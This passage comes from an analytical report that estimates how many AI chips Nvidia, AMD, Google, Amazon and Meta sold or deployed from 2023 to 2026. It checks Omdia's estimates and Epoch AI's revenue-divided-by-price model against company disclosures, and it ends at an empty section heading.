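Omdia also estimated that, among the largest customers, Microsoft and Meta each bought 150,000 H100s in 2023, while Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each bought 50,000. Reports disagree on whether these numbers covered a quarter or the year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* presents them alongside the third-quarter total, as though the companies had bought them all in that quarter. Its headline also describes Omdia's half a million H100s and A100s as H100s alone. Maruccia wrote in *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* that Omdia expected Microsoft and Meta to receive their 150,000 each by the end of 2023.

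The six companies' purchase figures are probably not quarterly, even though they add up to 500,000, roughly Omdia's total for the quarter. If they were, the six companies would have bought every chip Nvidia shipped, leaving none for CoreWeave or for server makers such as Dell, and the total would have no room for the A100s.

Omdia's estimates for 2024 show that its figure of 150,000 chips for Microsoft covers all of 2023, not just the third quarter. In December 2024, Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Hopper chips that year, more than triple the number in 2023, according to a Financial Times article republished by Today in the Markets as *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*. Microsoft's total for 2023 must therefore have been below 162,000. If it had bought 150,000 in the third quarter, it would have bought fewer than 12,000 in the other nine months,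 even though it was one of Nvidia's two largest customers at the time. Because both numbers come from Omdia, the comparison clarifies what the 150,000 covers but doesn't confirm that the estimate was accurate.

### Nvidia's largest customers in 2024

*Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) was one of several articles that reported Omdia's buyer estimates for 2024. Nvidia declined to comment on the estimates. Omdia based them on companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information, according to Today in the Markets.

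| Buyer | Hopper chips in 2024, by Omdia's estimate |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | About 230,000 |
| Tencent | About 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | About 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 |

The numbers for the two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Tencent, include the weaker H20. The figure for xAI and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, comes from Data Center Dynamics.

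Many news reports left out Oracle, but Epoch AI quotes Omdia's figure as 125,000. An article from The Register, reproduced in the forum post *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, supports that figure. It lists a total of 163,000 GPUs for Oracle, 23 per cent of them from AMD, which leaves about 125,500 from Nvidia.

According to The Register's article, Omdia put the total for Nvidia's 12 largest customers at over 2 million Hopper chips, more than triple the 2023 number. The buyers in the table account for 1.86 million. Analysys Mason's *High stakes for data-centre investors and operators* (2025) names CoreWeave and its competitor Lambda as two of the other four. CoreWeave disclosed that its fleet grew from 53,000 GPUs to 250,000 during 2024, and Epoch AI believes nearly all the added GPUs were Hopper chips. Adding those 197,000 brings the total to 2.06 million, in line with Omdia's.

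In a March 2025 slide, Nvidia said that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024. Omdia's figures for these four companies add up to 975,000, a quarter less.

Timing may explain some of the gap. Omdia's estimates appeared in mid-December, and Epoch AI suggests they may have covered only part of the year. If the companies bought at an even pace, leaving out December would account for about a third of the missing 325,000 chips, and leaving out the whole last quarter would account for all of them. However, the Financial Times presented the numbers as totals for the year. Nvidia may also have counted orders it had not yet delivered.

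Omdia's own dollar estimates also suggest that it undercounted the four companies' chips. It estimated worldwide server spending in 2024 at $229 billion and Nvidia's share at 43 per cent, or about $98 billion, which is close to Nvidia's compute revenue of $102.3 billion for fiscal 2025. At $30,000 each, the 975,000 chips it counted would cost about $29 billion, or 30 per cent of its total for Nvidia. Yet Nvidia said cloud companies accounted for about 45 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the middle of 2024 and 50 per cent at the end. The comparison is rough because the revenue includes servers and some early Blackwell chips, but those would have to be a very large part of the four companies' spending to explain the difference.

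The proportions in Omdia's table look more reliable than the totals, and Epoch AI uses only the proportions. It scales the estimates so that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle together account for 45 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue. On that basis, Microsoft accounts for 18 per cent, Meta 8.4, Amazon 7.4 and Google 6.3. Bloomberg analysts separately estimated 19, 9.3, 7.5 and 5.6 per cent. Epoch AI chose 45 per cent partly to match Bloomberg's total, so the overall level agrees by design, but the split among the companies comes from Omdia's data and still agrees quite closely with Bloomberg's.

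In January 2024, Meta gave a figure that Epoch AI describes as a plan to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year and to reach a total equivalent to 600,000 by the end of it. If that is right and Meta carried out the plan, Omdia's 2024 estimate of 224,000 is a third too low. But the 340,000 may instead have been the number of H100s Meta expected to own by the end of 2024, just as the 600,000 was a target for everything it owned. It should then be compared with Omdia's estimates for 2023 and 2024 combined, which total 374,000, or 10 per cent more. Meta has not confirmed whether it reached its target, so neither interpretation gives a firm count.

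Omdia's count for AMD fits the company's disclosures better. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips and Microsoft 96,000, and that four customers together bought 327,000 of the main model, the MI300X. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, those 327,000 chips would have brought in $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion. AMD disclosed more than $5 billion of revenue from AI GPUs in 2024. The rest of that revenue could have come from other models, such as the version AMD supplied for supercomputers.

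### Custom chips in 2024

Omdia also estimated how many custom chips large technology companies deployed in 2024: about 1.5 million TPUs at Google, 1.5 million MTIA chips at Meta, 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips at Amazon, and about 200,000 Maia chips at Microsoft. The total is about 4.5 million, more than twice the number of Hopper chips that Omdia attributed to Nvidia's 12 largest customers. As heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* points out, each of these custom chips is slower than a Hopper chip, so a plain unit count makes Nvidia look much less dominant than it was.

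Omdia's estimate of 1.5 million MTIA chips for 2024 alone conflicts with Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), which reports that Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" in total by March 2026. The estimate would be more than 50 per cent too high even if Meta had deployed nearly a million, and five times Meta's total if it had deployed 300,000.

Meta's spending also suggests a lower number. Epoch AI reports that Meta spent about $987 million in 2024 with Broadcom, which helps it develop the chips. Even if all of that money went on the chips, 1.5 million of them would have cost only about $660 each. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid at least $2,000 for the TPU v5e, a small chip for running models. At that price, Meta's money would have bought about 490,000 chips. MTIA chips may well be cheaper than TPUs, so the spending alone does not rule out Omdia's number, but it is easy to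 reconcile with Meta's.

Omdia may have included other Meta chips. In its 2023 commentary on servers, it discussed AI chips together with other specialised processors, including a video chip, 12 of which Meta fits in each server.

Alternatively, Omdia may have had a reasonable total for Google and Meta combined but divided it wrongly. Broadcom supplies both companies, and outsiders see mainly its combined revenue. In a press release, Omdia estimated TPU revenue at $6 billion to $9 billion and said this included a substantial number of MTIA chips, so its revenue estimate did not fully separate the two. If Meta accounted for between 200,000 and 1 million of the combined 3 million chips, Google deployed between 2 million and 2.8 million TPUs. The lower end matches Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 2 million TPUs delivered in 2024.

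Omdia's estimate for Amazon also looks high, though the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024, which would leave about a million older Trainium and Inferentia chips in Omdia's total. A SemiAnalysis chart implies that Amazon's suppliers produced only about 200,000 of the older chips that year. Omdia may have assumed more Trainium2s, but Amazon had received only about 1.4 million by February 2026, most of them in 2025.

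This disagreement has little effect on estimates of Amazon's computing power. Each older chip is about 30 per cent as fast as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would provide only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's custom chips through 2025.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Omdia's *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot* (Galabov, 2026) put shipments of AI racks with a capacity of 100 to 200 kilowatts at 28,000 in 2025 and forecast 71,000 for 2026. The vast majority are Nvidia's NVL72. The 2025 racks held 508,000 servers, or about 18 per rack, the same as in an NVL72. At 72 packages each, the racks would contain about 2 million packages in 2025 and 5.1 million in 2026, or slightly fewer if some racks are not Nvidia's.

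Huang counted 3 million Blackwell packages by the end of October 2025, a million more than would fit in the racks Omdia counted for the full year. Both figures may be right, because Huang's total includes chips from late 2024 and chips that buyers put into smaller servers in less dense racks. Server makers also ship a finished rack some time after Nvidia books the sale of its chips, so a count of racks falls well behind a count of chips when sales are growing quickly.

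Omdia's forecast for 2026 may prove too low. At $50,000 per package, slightly above the estimates Epoch AI cites for a Blackwell rack, 5.1 million packages would be worth $255 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone. That is $430 billion at an annual rate, including networking equipment, which is already far above the $286 billion that Omdia (2025) predicted in August 2025 for the whole market for AI data-centre chips by 2030.

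DIGITIMES published a broader count for 2025. DIGITIMES forecast that suppliers would ship more than 10 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators", 38 per cent more than in 2024, with Nvidia, Google and Amazon as the three largest. It had lowered its forecast for Nvidia because of delays to the GB200. (Epoch AI also has a figure of over 10 million for 2025, but it is in H100-equivalents, so the match is a coincidence.)

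The growth rate implies at least 7.2 million accelerators in 2024. Omdia's separate 2024 estimates for Nvidia's 12 largest customers, four AMD customers and the custom chips add up to about 6.8 million. The two totals are close, but this is not good evidence for either, because Omdia's includes the doubtful numbers for Meta and Amazon and leaves out Nvidia's smaller customers, and the two firms may not have counted the same products.

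DIGITIMES' forecast is more useful as a check on estimates of Amazon's shipments. DIGITIMES expected those shipments to grow by 114 per cent in 2025, which would take Omdia's 2024 count of 1.3 million chips to 2.8 million. But Amazon disclosed landing just over 2.1 million AI chips in the 12 months to April 2026, including chips from Nvidia. If the 2024 count was instead 500,000 (Epoch AI's 300,000 Trainium2s plus the 200,000 older chips that SemiAnalysis's chart implies), the same growth gives 1.07 million. Epoch AI's timeline has 1.1 million Trainium2s arriving in 2025, so the lower 2024 count is more likely.

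## Dividing Nvidia's revenue by chip prices

Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price of its chips gives a unit count. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales this way and has published the whole model, including its code. For each chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

N = R × h × s ÷ p

The number of units of a chip that Nvidia sold in a quarter equals its compute revenue, times the share of that revenue that comes from hardware, times the chip's share of hardware revenue, divided by the chip's average selling price. Adding up the results for every chip and quarter gives the total. Nvidia reports its compute revenue, but the two shares and the price have to be estimated from executives' comments, press reports and analysts' figures.

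### From total revenue to revenue by chip

Until 2026 Nvidia routinely reported networking revenue separately from compute, so removing it required no guesswork.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
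| 2026, first three quarters | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Compute revenue still includes some software and a cloud service, DGX Cloud. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 per cent of compute revenue. Nvidia runs DGX Cloud mostly on chips that it has sold to other companies and rents back, so treating the service's revenue as chip sales would count some chips twice.

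The next step is to split the hardware revenue between chips. Nvidia does not regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives often comment on it when they present results. They put Blackwell at nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Hopper sales outside China then rose again for a quarter, although Nvidia had described the transition to Blackwell as nearly complete. Hopper sales had fallen to about $2 billion in the quarter from August to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

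Nvidia's comments from earlier years are vaguer. It described H100 revenue as "much higher" than A100 revenue by January 2023, and said A100 revenue was declining by that September. Epoch AI estimates from remarks like these that the H100 and H200 made up about 80 per cent of revenue across 2023 and 2024.

### What the chips cost

Nvidia has no public price list for its main AI chips. The last flagship AI product it gave an official price may have been an A100 server, at $199,000 in 2020. Prices therefore come from analysts and press reports, and those for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000.

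Some of this spread comes from the dates of the estimates and some from what the price includes. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in a standard H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, but didn't specify whether that included a server. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis quoted $20,000 to $23,000 after price cuts. In 2025, it estimated that the largest cloud companies paid $190,000 for an entire server, less than its estimate for the GPUs alone two years earlier.

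The average Hopper price may have fallen less than the price of an H100, because Epoch AI counts the H200 together with the H100. The H200's extra memory adds roughly $1,000 to the cost of making the chip, which would add about $4,000 to the price if Nvidia kept its usual gross margin of about 75 per cent.

Estimates of Blackwell prices start from either a single chip or a rack of 72. In March 2024 Huang put the price of a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75 to 80 per cent. SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a rack of B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip.

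The B300, an upgrade that Nvidia introduced in mid-2025, has about 100 gigabytes more memory and probably costs 10 to 20 per cent more. HSBC put a rack of B300s at $3 million. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, but it buys far fewer AI chips than the big cloud companies and probably gets a smaller discount.

From this evidence, Epoch AI chose the following ranges:

| Chip | Period | Price range |
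|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 | From late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | From mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

### Revenue from the rest of the server

Nvidia's compute revenue includes sales of both bare chips and complete servers. Dividing all of it by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips, because some of the money paid for processors, cases and power supplies. Dividing it by the price of a full server per GPU gives too few, because Nvidia does not build most of the servers its chips go into. With SemiAnalysis's 2023 prices, $10 billion of H100 revenue works out to 417,000 chips at the bare-chip price and 294,000 at the server price.

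For Hopper, the right price is much closer to the bare chip's price. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If a complete server sells for 38 per cent more than its GPUs, the other parts make up a little over a quarter of its price. Those parts would then bring in only 5 or 6 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Nvidia books some of that as networking.

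The problem is greater for Blackwell, because customers buy most of these chips in racks that also contain a lot of networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately from compute. Networking made up 18 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter Epoch AI examined, and Epoch AI treats this as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price. Subtracting 18 per cent from SemiAnalysis's figure of $44,000 to $49,000 per chip leaves about $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000 for the B200, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

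### One quarter as an example

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia was selling three very different products. Nvidia (2026) reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 77 per cent, so compute revenue in the 2025 quarter was about $34.1 billion. If 97 per cent of that was hardware, there is $33.1 billion to divide between the chips.

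Blackwell's share of nearly 70 per cent comes to about $23.2 billion. Nvidia also sold $4.6 billion of H20s, its Hopper model for China, before the United States blocked their export in April. That leaves $5.3 billion for the H100 and H200, or 16 per cent of the total, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 15 to 20 per cent for the first half of the year. The middle prices below are geometric means, the square root of the low price times the high price.

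| Chip | Revenue | Middle price | Chips at the middle price | Chips across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.2 billion | $37,200 | 620,000 | 550,000–700,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $25,600 | 210,000 | 180,000–240,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 350,000–460,000 |
| Total | $33.1 billion | | 1.23 million | 1.08–1.40 million |

The H20 brought in 14 per cent of the revenue but made up a third of the chips, so dividing the whole $33.1 billion by the B200's price would give about 890,000 chips, more than a quarter too few.

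### How errors in price and mix affect the count

An error in price directly affects the count. If every price in the example were 10 per cent lower, the total would be 11 per cent higher.

An error in the product mix affects the counts of individual chips more than the total. Suppose 5 per cent of the hardware revenue, about $1.7 billion, came from the H100 and H200 rather than Blackwell. The total would rise by only about 20,000 chips, or less than 2 per cent, but the count of H100s and H200s would rise by almost a third. The total changes more when the error involves a cheaper chip. Moving the same sum from Blackwell to a chip priced like the H20 would add about 100,000 chips, or 8 per cent.

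Several inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI combines them with Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 90 per cent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

According to its database's changelog, Epoch AI draws Nvidia's prices from a log-normal distribution, which never produces a negative price. Errors are multiplicative, so the true price is as likely to be at least 20 per cent above the median as to be at most the median divided by 1.2.

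Sampling usually gives a narrower range than setting every input to its extreme. In the example, setting all three prices to their highest or lowest values gives 1.08 million to 1.40 million chips. Treating the price ranges as 90 per cent intervals and drawing each price independently gives about 1.14 million to 1.33 million, because a high price drawn for one chip is often offset by a low price drawn for another.

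The narrower range is justified only if the errors for the three chips tend to cancel out. They won't if analysts tend to overestimate what large customers pay Nvidia, because the estimates for all three chips will then be wrong in the same direction. The range also doesn't account for anything missing from the model, such as sales of the L40, or for possible mistakes in the code.

### Comparison with Nvidia's totals for Hopper and Blackwell

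The model estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell packages outside China through October 2025. Huang's totals that month were 4 million and 3 million, so the model is about 8 per cent high on Hopper and 15 per cent low on Blackwell. The combined totals are 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Huang's figures, a difference of about 2 per cent.

Rounding could explain the whole difference for Hopper, since Huang might well have called 4.3 million "4 million", but not for Blackwell, where his 6 million dies mean at least 2.75 million packages even if he rounded up. Timing doesn't explain much either, because Nvidia's fiscal quarter also ended in late October.

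The revenue figures differ more than the Hopper counts. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share and gets about $126 billion, while Huang gave $100 billion. He may have been rounding to the nearest hundred billion. But if $126 billion is right and Nvidia sold fewer than 4.5 million Hopper chips, the average price was more than $28,000, well above most reports of H100 prices from 2024 onwards. At $25,000 per chip, the same revenue would mean about 5 million chips, which Huang would not have rounded down to 4 million.

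Epoch AI suggests that its estimate of Nvidia's Hopper revenue might be too high because some of the money may have paid for other server parts, software or L40s, or because it may have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell. The L40 is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because its sales would have to be close to $20 billion, far above the one forecast Epoch AI found.

Geography might also contribute to the differences. If Huang's totals left out all of Asia, his Hopper figures should be lower than Epoch AI's, which leave out only China. But his Blackwell figure should then be lower too, and it is higher, so this exclusion would make the Blackwell gap harder to explain.

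If the model assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, that would explain why its Hopper count is too high and its Blackwell count too low. Lowering the Hopper count to exactly 4 million would shift about $9 billion to Blackwell, enough for roughly 220,000 more packages at Blackwell prices. The Blackwell count would then be 2.76 million packages, just enough to round to 6 million dies. However, Nvidia's comments about the split in 2025 were fairly specific, so a $9 billion error seems large.

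Lower Blackwell prices are a simpler explanation. The model's Blackwell counts and middle prices imply revenue of about $100 billion. Spread over 3 million packages, that is about $33,000 each, the bottom of the B200's price range. HSBC's estimates and Huang's early range of $30,000 to $40,000 also point to prices around this level. Some customers also bought standalone B200s or the less powerful B100, which cost less than the rack versions that Epoch AI uses for its prices. Overestimating the B300's share would not be enough to explain the gap, because even if every Blackwell chip were a B200 at the middle price, $100 billion would buy only about 2.7 million.

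An error of 15 per cent is small compared with the disagreements between market-research firms. It is also well within the usual interval in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which spans a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An interval that wide around 2.54 million would run from 1.7 million to 3.8 million, so the comparison with Huang's figure was not a demanding test.

### The code error of January 2026

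On 29 January 2026, the month it released the database, Epoch AI reported a bug in the Nvidia model. The code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch AI intended, which made the unit counts too low. After the fix, the model's estimate of H100 and H200 sales was higher than the number Nvidia had apparently sold. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought its total for the two chips almost back to its level before the fix.

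The Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 therefore depend partly on Huang's unit total, the figure that the model appears to match. Epoch AI acknowledges in its notes that it adjusted these prices upwards because of both server revenue and Huang's total. The effect is clearest for 2024, when Epoch AI's price range starts at $25,000, although the reports it cites put the H100 at $20,000 to $25,000 by late that year.

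Raising the prices was reasonable. Huang had access to Nvidia's sales records, while most of the press reports relied on outside analysts, so his total is better evidence of the average price. But because his total was used to set the prices, it can't also independently confirm them. Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and describes them as "corroborated" by Nvidia's disclosures, but that claim is too strong for the Hopper estimates.

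The original model came close to Huang's Hopper total only because a coding error had raised its chip prices, which were otherwise too low to fit that total. A model can therefore closely match a disclosed total even when it isn't working properly.

The Blackwell comparison is a better guide to the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI does not mention changing any prices to fit Huang's Blackwell total, and a 15 per cent gap remains. But it was not a blind test, since Huang gave his figures before Epoch AI released its database. A blind test would require Nvidia to publish a new total after Epoch AI had published an estimate for the same period.

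### AMD's AI chips

The method is harder to apply to AMD because its AI chip revenue must also be estimated. AMD reports revenue from its AI accelerators, called Instinct, and its ordinary server processors as a single data-centre figure, so Epoch AI estimates the Instinct share from the company's occasional comments. AMD disclosed that Instinct revenue was more than $5 billion in 2024 and that MI300 revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates the other three quarters at about $0.7 billion, $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion.

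The estimates for 2025 are less certain. Instinct sales were weak in the second quarter, when new American export rules blocked AMD's chip for China and demand for another model, the MI325X, disappointed. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue that quarter was between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. It puts the price of the MI325X at $10,000 to $20,000, a range that includes its estimate for the older MI300X. Combining the extremes of revenue and price gives 40,000 to 130,000 chips. The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, whereas in the Nvidia example, varying only the prices changed the total by about 30 per cent from one extreme to the other.

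The 2024 figures allow a closer comparison with Omdia's count of 327,000 MI300Xs for four customers, including Meta and Microsoft. About $0.3 billion of AMD's $5 billion came from 44,500 MI300As, a different model, for the American supercomputer El Capitan. At Epoch AI's price of $10,000 to $15,000, the remaining $4.7 billion would buy 313,000 to 470,000 MI300Xs. Omdia's count is near the bottom of this range, which is consistent with AMD also selling MI300Xs to other companies.

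Prices for the largest buyers suggest a total somewhat above Omdia's. Citi, another bank, estimated that Microsoft paid about $10,000 per MI300X. If all four of Omdia's customers paid that much, their chips cost $3.3 billion. The other $1.4 billion would buy about 95,000 more at $15,000 each, for a total of roughly 420,000. Both estimates use AMD's revenue, but Omdia also used server shipments and supply-chain information, so the shared revenue figure doesn't fully explain their agreement. However, the range is wide enough to fit many other counts, and AMD has not provided a unit total that would narrow it.

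### Nvidia's sales up to October 2026

Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown so quickly that the company took in more from data centres in the four quarters from November 2025 to October 2026 (about $334 billion) than in the previous 15 quarters combined ($309 billion).

Nvidia has also changed how it divides this revenue. In May 2026 it announced that it would start reporting data-centre sales by type of customer, and it gave the compute and networking figures "under the previous sub-markets". In August, Nvidia (2026) announced data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion in a press release that did not include the compute or networking figures. According to Fortune (2026), $49 billion of this came from the largest cloud and internet companies. Anyone estimating units needs to know how much of the revenue came from chips, which the split by customer does not show.

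The table assumes that compute stayed at 80 per cent of data-centre revenue after April 2026, its share in the quarter ending that month. The figures for the first quarter are calculated backwards from the growth rates Nvidia reported for the following quarter.

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025–January 2026 | About $62 billion | About $51 billion |
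| February–April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion |
| May–July 2026 | $89.0 billion | About $71 billion |
| August–October 2026 | $107.6 billion | About $86 billion |

Nvidia's revenue for the latest quarter includes $20 billion from Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's new Vera processors. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price per system. When Nvidia forecast the $20 billion in August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* described it as revenue from systems, so the figure probably includes networking and other parts as well as GPUs.

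A rough estimate can start from the price of a B300 rack, which is $3 million to $4 million. At that price, $20 billion would buy 5,000 to 6,700 racks, which hold 360,000 to 480,000 packages. Rubin racks probably cost more because Rubin is newer and faster. If they cost 50 per cent more, the count would be 240,000 to 320,000. A reasonable range for Rubin's first quarter is therefore about 240,000 to 480,000 packages, and the lower half seems more likely.

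Most of the other chips Nvidia sold that quarter were Blackwell. Subtracting the $20 billion, networking revenue and a small allowance for software leaves about $68 billion. At the B300's price of $38,000 to $49,000, that is 1.4 million to 1.8 million packages. Including Rubin, Nvidia probably sold 1.6 million to 2.3 million packages that quarter.

Two changes at Nvidia could make these counts too high. It now sells more data-centre products that are not GPUs, including standalone Vera processors and an accelerator based on technology from the chip company Groq. The prices analysts use may also be out of date. In August, Nvidia expected rising memory costs to reduce its gross margin to 71 or 72 per cent by the end of the fiscal year, and expected the margin to recover partly as it adjusted its prices, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. Shilov reported in November that higher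 costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If prices rise by 10 per cent and an analyst keeps using the old ones, the unit count will be 10 per cent too high.

On the other hand, the comparison with Huang's October 2025 total suggests that Epoch AI's original Blackwell prices were already too high, which would make the counts too low. If those prices are left unadjusted, Nvidia sold about 5.2 million to 6.9 million packages over the four quarters to October 2026. Adding the 3 million Blackwell packages that Huang had already reported brings the total to 8.2 million to 9.9 million, which would put Nvidia on course to reach his forecast of 10 million Blackwell and Rubin packages by the end of 2026.

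## Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Until 2026 Google bought TPUs only for itself and its cloud customers, so it had no TPU sales to report. Any estimate based on revenue has to start from the accounts of Broadcom, which sells the chips to Google. But Broadcom's AI revenue also includes networking equipment and custom chips for other companies, and TPUs have no market price to divide it by. Epoch AI estimates the missing pieces one at a time:

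N = A × x × g ÷ p

A is Broadcom's AI revenue, x is the share of it that comes from custom chips, g is Google's share of the custom-chip revenue, and p is the average price Google pays for a TPU. The price is also calculated, as p = c ÷ (1 − m), where c is the cost of making the chip and m is Broadcom's gross margin, the fraction of the price left after that cost.

Only A appears in Broadcom's accounts every quarter, and errors in the other inputs compound. If x and g were each 5 per cent too high and the price 10 per cent too low, the count would be 22 per cent too high. As in its Nvidia estimates, Epoch AI samples the uncertain inputs at random to get a range for the count.

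### What Google spends

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for fiscal 2024, which ended around the start of November. Its executives have said that custom chips make up roughly 65 to 70 per cent of AI revenue, which would be about $8 billion to $8.5 billion that year. Subtracting Meta's $987 million leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

This subtraction assumes that Google and Meta were Broadcom's only significant customers. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* lists ByteDance as a likely third. If ByteDance had spent $500 million, the estimates of Google's spending and TPU count would both be about 7 per cent lower.

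In fiscal 2025 Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, which implies about $13 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assigns around 90 per cent of this to Google, or roughly $12 billion. It also scaled up the 2024 figure by about 75 per cent, in line with the growth in Google's capital spending, and got $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts' models give $11 billion to $13 billion. Neither comparison is a strong check, because capital spending also pays for buildings and Nvidia chips, and the other analysts presumably started from the same Broadcom accounts.

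### What a TPU costs

Epoch AI adds up four manufacturing costs: the compute die, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging, and, together, the circuit board, power hardware, assembly and testing. The compute die's cost depends on the wafer price, the die's size and the share of dies that work. Epoch AI leaves out networking because Broadcom reports that revenue separately.

The table combines these costs and prices with the computing power per chip in Epoch AI's quarterly data.

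| TPU version | Cost to make | Price to Google | Middle price | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 0.14 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.3 |

To get from cost to price, Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom's gross margin is around 60 per cent and could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 65 per cent. At 60 per cent, $1,000 of manufacturing cost is 40 per cent of the price, so the chip sells for $2,500. The same $1 billion of spending buys very different numbers of this chip across the range:

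| Gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $1,000 to make | Chips bought with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | 500,000 |
| 60% | $2,500 | 400,000 |
| 65% | $2,857 | 350,000 |

Moving from 60 to 50 per cent therefore raises the count by a quarter, and moving to 65 per cent lowers it by an eighth.

Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75 per cent. During 2025 Broadcom consistently said that margins on custom chips were lower than that, and hinted that they were also below the average for its chip business, which was in the mid to high 60s. The bank UBS estimated 55 per cent. When someone suggested 45 to 50 per cent on an earnings call in early 2026, Tan rejected the figure and said the AI business would be fairly consistent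 with the rest of Broadcom's chips. Epoch AI takes this to mean 60 to 65 per cent. Tan had an incentive to present high margins to investors, but he also had the accounts, so 45 per cent looks too low.

### The price of Ironwood

Outside estimates agree closely with Epoch AI's prices for the older chips. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. The same firm put the v7 (Ironwood) at $8,000, but The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

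The higher prices fit the other evidence better. If an Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, selling it for $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31 to 43 per cent, below even the figure Tan rejected. At $13,000, the margin would be 58 to 65 per cent. The $8,000 estimate could still be right if Epoch AI has overestimated the manufacturing cost.

Ironwood made up only about 80,000 of the 2.35 million TPUs that Epoch AI counts from January to early November 2025, so its price barely affects that total. The price matters much more in 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives Broadcom's AI revenue as $16.7 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. If custom chips still made up 65 to 70 per cent of that revenue, and Google accounted for 78 per cent of custom-chip revenue, as HSBC forecast for the year, Google spent about $8.8 billion. If Google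 spent it all on Ironwood, it would have bought 1.1 million chips at $8,000 each, 730,000 at $12,000 or 680,000 at $13,000.

### Which versions Google bought

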